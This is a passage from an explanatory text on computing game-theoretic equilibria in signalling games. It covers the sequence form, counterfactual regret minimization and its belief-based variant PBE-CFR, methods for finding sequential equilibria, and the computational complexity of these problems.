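Now suppose the Strong type always claims and the Weak type claims with probability $k$. The odds of Weak to Strong after a claim are $k$ to 1. The report "Weak" triples these odds and the report "Strong" divides them by three, so player 2 gives way after "Strong". The Weak type is indifferent only if she faces a fight with probability 1/3, so player 2 must fight with probability 4/9 after the report "Weak" (¾ × 4/9 = 1/3). Player 2 randomises only when the odds are 2 to 1, so $3k = 2$ and $k = 2/3$. The Strong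 type faces a fight with probability ¼ × 4/9 = 1/9 and is willing to claim, so this is an equilibrium. Player 2's expected payoff is 7/6, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without a scout in which both types always claim.

The equilibrium without claims still exists, but it requires a more extreme belief. To deter the Strong type, player 2 must fight at least half of her claims. The scout reports "Weak" for only a quarter of them, so player 2 must sometimes fight even after the report "Strong". Player 2 will do so only if the odds that the claimant is Weak are at least two to one after this report, and therefore at least six to one before it. This means believing that an unexpected claimant is Weak with probability at least 6/7, compared with 2/3 without the scout. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not require this calculation, because it allows the beliefs after the two reports to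 be unrelated.

### The sequence form

The number of guesses doubles with each additional type that has two moves, so larger games need a computer. If five players have ten types each, the expanded tree contains 100,000 copies of the base tree, but each player has only ten versions of each information set.

Listing complete plans makes the problem much worse, but the sequence form avoids this. For the earlier player with ten types and more than a billion plans, it needs only 61 numbers. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014) credits Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel with using it in the 1990s to compute equilibria of two-player games.

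A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree. Its weight $x(s)$ is the product of the probabilities of those moves. Under perfect recall, only one sequence $s_I$ of the player's moves leads to each information set $I$, so the weights have to satisfy

$$x(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_a x(s_I a) = x(s_I) \quad \text{for every } I.$$

These conditions are linear. The probability of move $a$ at $I$ is $x(s_I a)/x(s_I)$ if $x(s_I)$ is positive. With two players, the expected payoff is a sum over the leaves in which each term multiplies one weight of player 1 by one weight of player 2, so the payoff is linear in one player's weights when the other's are fixed.

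This is especially useful in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Player 1 can then find the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff by solving a linear program, which can be done in polynomial time.

As an example, suppose player 1 gets 0 without a claim and 1 if player 2 gives way. A fight gives her 2 if she is Strong and −2 if she is Weak. Player 2 gets the negative of her payoff, and the prior is one half. If the types claim with probabilities $x_S$ and $x_W$, the program is to maximise $v$ subject to

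$$v \le x_S - x_W, \qquad v \le \tfrac12 x_S + \tfrac12 x_W, \qquad 0 \le x_S, x_W \le 1.$$

The first two limits are her expected payoffs if player 2 fights and if player 2 gives way. The solution is $x_S = 1$, $x_W = \tfrac13$ and $v = \tfrac23$. A similar program for player 2 shows that player 2 fights one claim in three.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

For very large games, such as full-size poker, programmers often use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It plays the game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards moves that would have done better:

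1. Start with equal probabilities for all moves at every information set.
2. At each information set of player $i$, calculate the value of each move. This is the sum, over the nodes in the set, of the expected payoff after the move times the probability that chance and the other players would lead play to that node. Leave out player $i$'s own earlier probabilities, as if $i$ had tried to get there.
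3. Subtract the value of the current mixture of moves. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that move. Add it to the move's total from earlier rounds.
4. In the next round, choose moves in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, use equal probabilities again.
5. After many rounds, return the average strategy. In this average, weight each round by the probability that the player's own moves would have led to the information set.

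In the zero-sum game above, the first round goes as follows.

| Information set | Move | Value | Value of the mixture | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player 1 | Claim | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Strong player 1 | No claim | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Weak player 1 | Claim | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Weak player 1 | No claim | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Player 2 | Fight | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Player 2 | Give way | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

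In round 2, only the Strong type claims and player 2 always fights. Fighting a Strong claimant is a mistake, so player 2 gives way from round 4 to round 9. This makes claiming attractive to the Weak type, who starts in round 7. By round 10, player 2 fights again with probability 0.6. Play keeps swinging, but the averages approach the solution of the linear program. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, and the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

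This does not rule out empty threats. If the other players stop going to an information set, the probabilities in step 2 shrink towards zero, so the regrets hardly change and the player may never learn to move well there. CFR also returns no beliefs.

### Adding beliefs to CFR

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, by Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, changes CFR in two ways to address this. The resulting algorithm, PBE-CFR, is designed to find perfect Bayesian equilibria in two-player games, using Bonanno's definition, which ranks nodes by plausibility.

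The first change is to weight the nodes of an information set by the player's current beliefs. These weights always add up to one, so a bad move produces regret even at information sets that play never reaches. The final average also counts every round equally.

The second change is to update beliefs after each round. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule on the path and a plausibility order built from the current strategies off the path. It finds the most plausible nodes in each off-path information set and divides the probability equally among them. In version B, if neither type claims, the two claims are equally plausible in this order. Player 2 would then assign Weak a probability of one half after an unexpected claim, whatever the prior, and would give way. The algorithm therefore tends to move away from the equilibrium without claims, although Bonanno's definition allows it.

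For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues state a theorem that the result converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Their bound on what player $i$ can gain by changing one move at $I$ is

$$\frac{\Delta_i\, |A(I)|}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between player $i$'s highest and lowest payoffs and $|A(I)|$ is the number of moves. In the zero-sum claim game, $\Delta_i$ is 4 and there are two moves, so a bound of 0.01 takes 640,000 rounds.

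The proof seems to need more support for one step, which treats as true by definition that the average strategy has no more regret than the rounds had on average. Suppose the Strong type always claims, while the Weak type always claims in half the rounds and never claims in the others. After a claim, player 2's belief in Weak is one half in the first set of rounds and zero in the second. The average belief is one quarter, at which fighting and giving way are equally good. But in the average strategy the Weak type claims half the time, so the correct belief is one third and player 2 should fight. Ordinary CFR avoids this problem because it gives more weight to rounds in which claims are more common.

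The experiments used general-sum games, which the theorem does not cover. Konicki and colleagues generated about 2,000 of them from two variants of the card game Goofspiel, with payoffs of around 10. For each solution, they measured the most a player could gain by changing a single move at any information set, given the beliefs there. The table shows the averages.

| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Smaller variant | Larger variant |
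|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These gains are tiny, but running ten times as many rounds reduces them by only 30% and 15%. If they shrank at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, they would fall by 68%, so the table does not show that they go to zero. PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but their running times were of the same order of magnitude.

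Konicki and colleagues also tested whether better behaviour off the path is useful in practice. They used both algorithms in a program that builds a simplified model of a large game from simulations, solves the model and adds new strategies that do well against the solution. PBE-CFR mostly led to better models of a Goofspiel variant. In a bargaining game with private valuations and outside offers, neither algorithm was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest that this is because most information sets in the bargaining models had only one node, so beliefs made little difference.

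### Finding every sequential equilibrium

PBE-CFR returns one equilibrium. Graf and colleagues instead write down a system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose solutions are exactly the sequential equilibria of a game. The unknowns are the probability of each move and the belief at each node. Sequential rationality is the easier condition to express, because the one-deviation principle means that only single moves need to be compared.

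Consistency is harder because Kreps and Wilson define it with infinite sequences of trembles. Graf and colleagues use a result of Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny to replace the sequences with finitely many equations. The earlier game with Strong, Medium and Weak claimants shows how this works. For each of the two unexpected moves, ploughing and grazing, there was an equation linking the ratio of Weak to Medium after the move to their ratio after the claim. Dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown ratio after the claim, and multiplying out the fractions gives

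$$\mu(W \mid p)\, \mu(M \mid g)\, \sigma(p \mid M)\, \sigma(g \mid W) = \mu(M \mid p)\, \mu(W \mid g)\, \sigma(p \mid W)\, \sigma(g \mid M),$$

where $W$ and $M$ are the types and $p$ and $g$ the moves. The equation has no denominators, so it still holds in the limit. If both types plough and graze half the time, certainty of Weak after ploughing and of Medium after grazing makes the left side 1/4 and the right side 0. The equation therefore rules out these beliefs without any mention of trembles.

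To find all such equations, the program takes logarithms, which turns products of probabilities into sums. It then looks for combinations in which the unknown tremble rates cancel. There are infinitely many such combinations, but a finite set generates the rest. Finding this set involves up to $3^M$ geometric problems, where $M$ is the number of moves plus the number of pairs of nodes that share an information set. With ten moves and ten pairs, there could be about 3.5 billion problems.

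The program then passes the system to Mathematica, which can describe infinitely many solutions at once. In one example, player 1 chooses a or b and gets 0 whatever happens. Player 2 does not see the choice and can either end the game or continue and choose e or f. Mathematica returns three cases, and player 2 continues in all of them. Player 2 then chooses f if player 1 chooses a with probability below two thirds, and e if the probability is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, player 2 may mix e and f in any way. The same method can solve a family of games whose payoffs contain unknown parameters.

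This step's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend the program only for small games, including small signalling games, and for teaching.

### Following a path to one equilibrium

*A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, by Cao and Dang, gives a way to construct the trembles that Kreps and Wilson left unspecified. Every move must have positive probability, but a move that is worse than another at the same information set by more than $\gamma$ may have probability at most $\varepsilon$. We first let $\varepsilon$ go to zero and then $\gamma$. The allowance $\gamma$ distinguishes sequential equilibrium from trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. If a move is worse only because of the trembles, the difference eventually falls within $\gamma$, so a player may still choose that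 move.

Cao and Dang compute an equilibrium by starting with an easy artificial game and gradually turning it into the real one. At $t = 1$, players care only about staying close to a given starting strategy, so that strategy is the unique solution. As $t$ falls to zero, they care less about staying close to it and more about the real payoffs. The solutions form a smooth curve, which the program follows in small steps until $t$ is below 0.00001.

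An older method in Gambit, a software package for game theory, also follows a curve. Players choose better moves more often, and this tendency strengthens along the curve. In a test game whose only sequential equilibrium includes a move with probability 2/7 (about 0.285714), Gambit returned 0.284830 and Cao and Dang's method returned 0.285710. The greater accuracy takes a lot of computing time. On ten random seven-player games, the faster of Cao and Dang's two versions averaged 37 minutes and took more than two hours on the slowest game.

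### How hard the problems are

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the input, which here is the expanded tree. The two most important classes of problems here are PPAD and FIXP$_a$. PPAD contains problems in which a path is sure to lead to a solution but may be exponentially long. FIXP$_a$ contains problems of approximating a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. A problem in a class is complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the complete problems of either class.

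| Equilibrium | Finding one, two players | Approximating one, three or more players | Verifying one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | Polynomial time |
| Sequential | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | A finite test exists |
| Trembling-hand perfect | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | NP-hard with three players |
| Proper | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | NP-hard with two players |

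The second and third columns apply to general-sum games with perfect recall. The number of players matters because in some three-player games every equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which a computer can only approximate. Etessami shows that approximating a sequential equilibrium, including its beliefs, is no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium. The same must be true of any version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that is weaker than sequential equilibrium but stronger than Nash equilibrium, since a method that finds a sequential equilibrium also finds one of these.

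It is easier to find strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. This problem is PPAD-complete for any number of players, but such strategies may be far from every exact equilibrium unless the permitted gain is extremely small. Some related problems are harder. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even with two players, and finding the equilibrium at the end of a path like Cao and Dang's is PSPACE-complete. Without perfect recall, solving even a one-player game is NP-hard.

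The most recent result, in the last row of the table, is about proper equilibrium, which Myerson defined in 1978. In a proper equilibrium, mistakes that lose more payoff are much rarer than those that lose less. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) settled how hard it is to find one in a game tree. The standard method seems to require sorting all of a player's plans by payoff, and a player with 50 types and two moves has $2^{50}$ plans. Zhang and colleagues prove that, even in Bayesian games, computing the best response this method needs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Their alternative sorts only the 50 possible single mistakes, from smallest loss to largest, and makes each much rarer than the one before.

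Verifying an equilibrium can be harder than finding one. For weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, verification takes polynomial time, because each information set is a one-player problem given the beliefs and the other players' strategies. Konicki and colleagues' procedure for Bonanno's version is also fast, but it tests only one changed move at a time. It would therefore accept the contradictory beliefs in the earlier guessing game, where player 2 could gain only by changing two moves together. For a sequential equilibrium with given beliefs, Graf and colleagues' test solves only one of the $3^M$ geometric problems, but that problem can still produce a very large number of equations.

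The NP-hardness results rule out fast algorithms only if P differs from NP, and the completeness results do so only if PPAD or FIXP$_a$ contains problems that no fast algorithm can solve. Neither condition has been proved. The main exception is two-player zero-sum games, where even a proper equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. Its strategies are always part of some sequential equilibrium.
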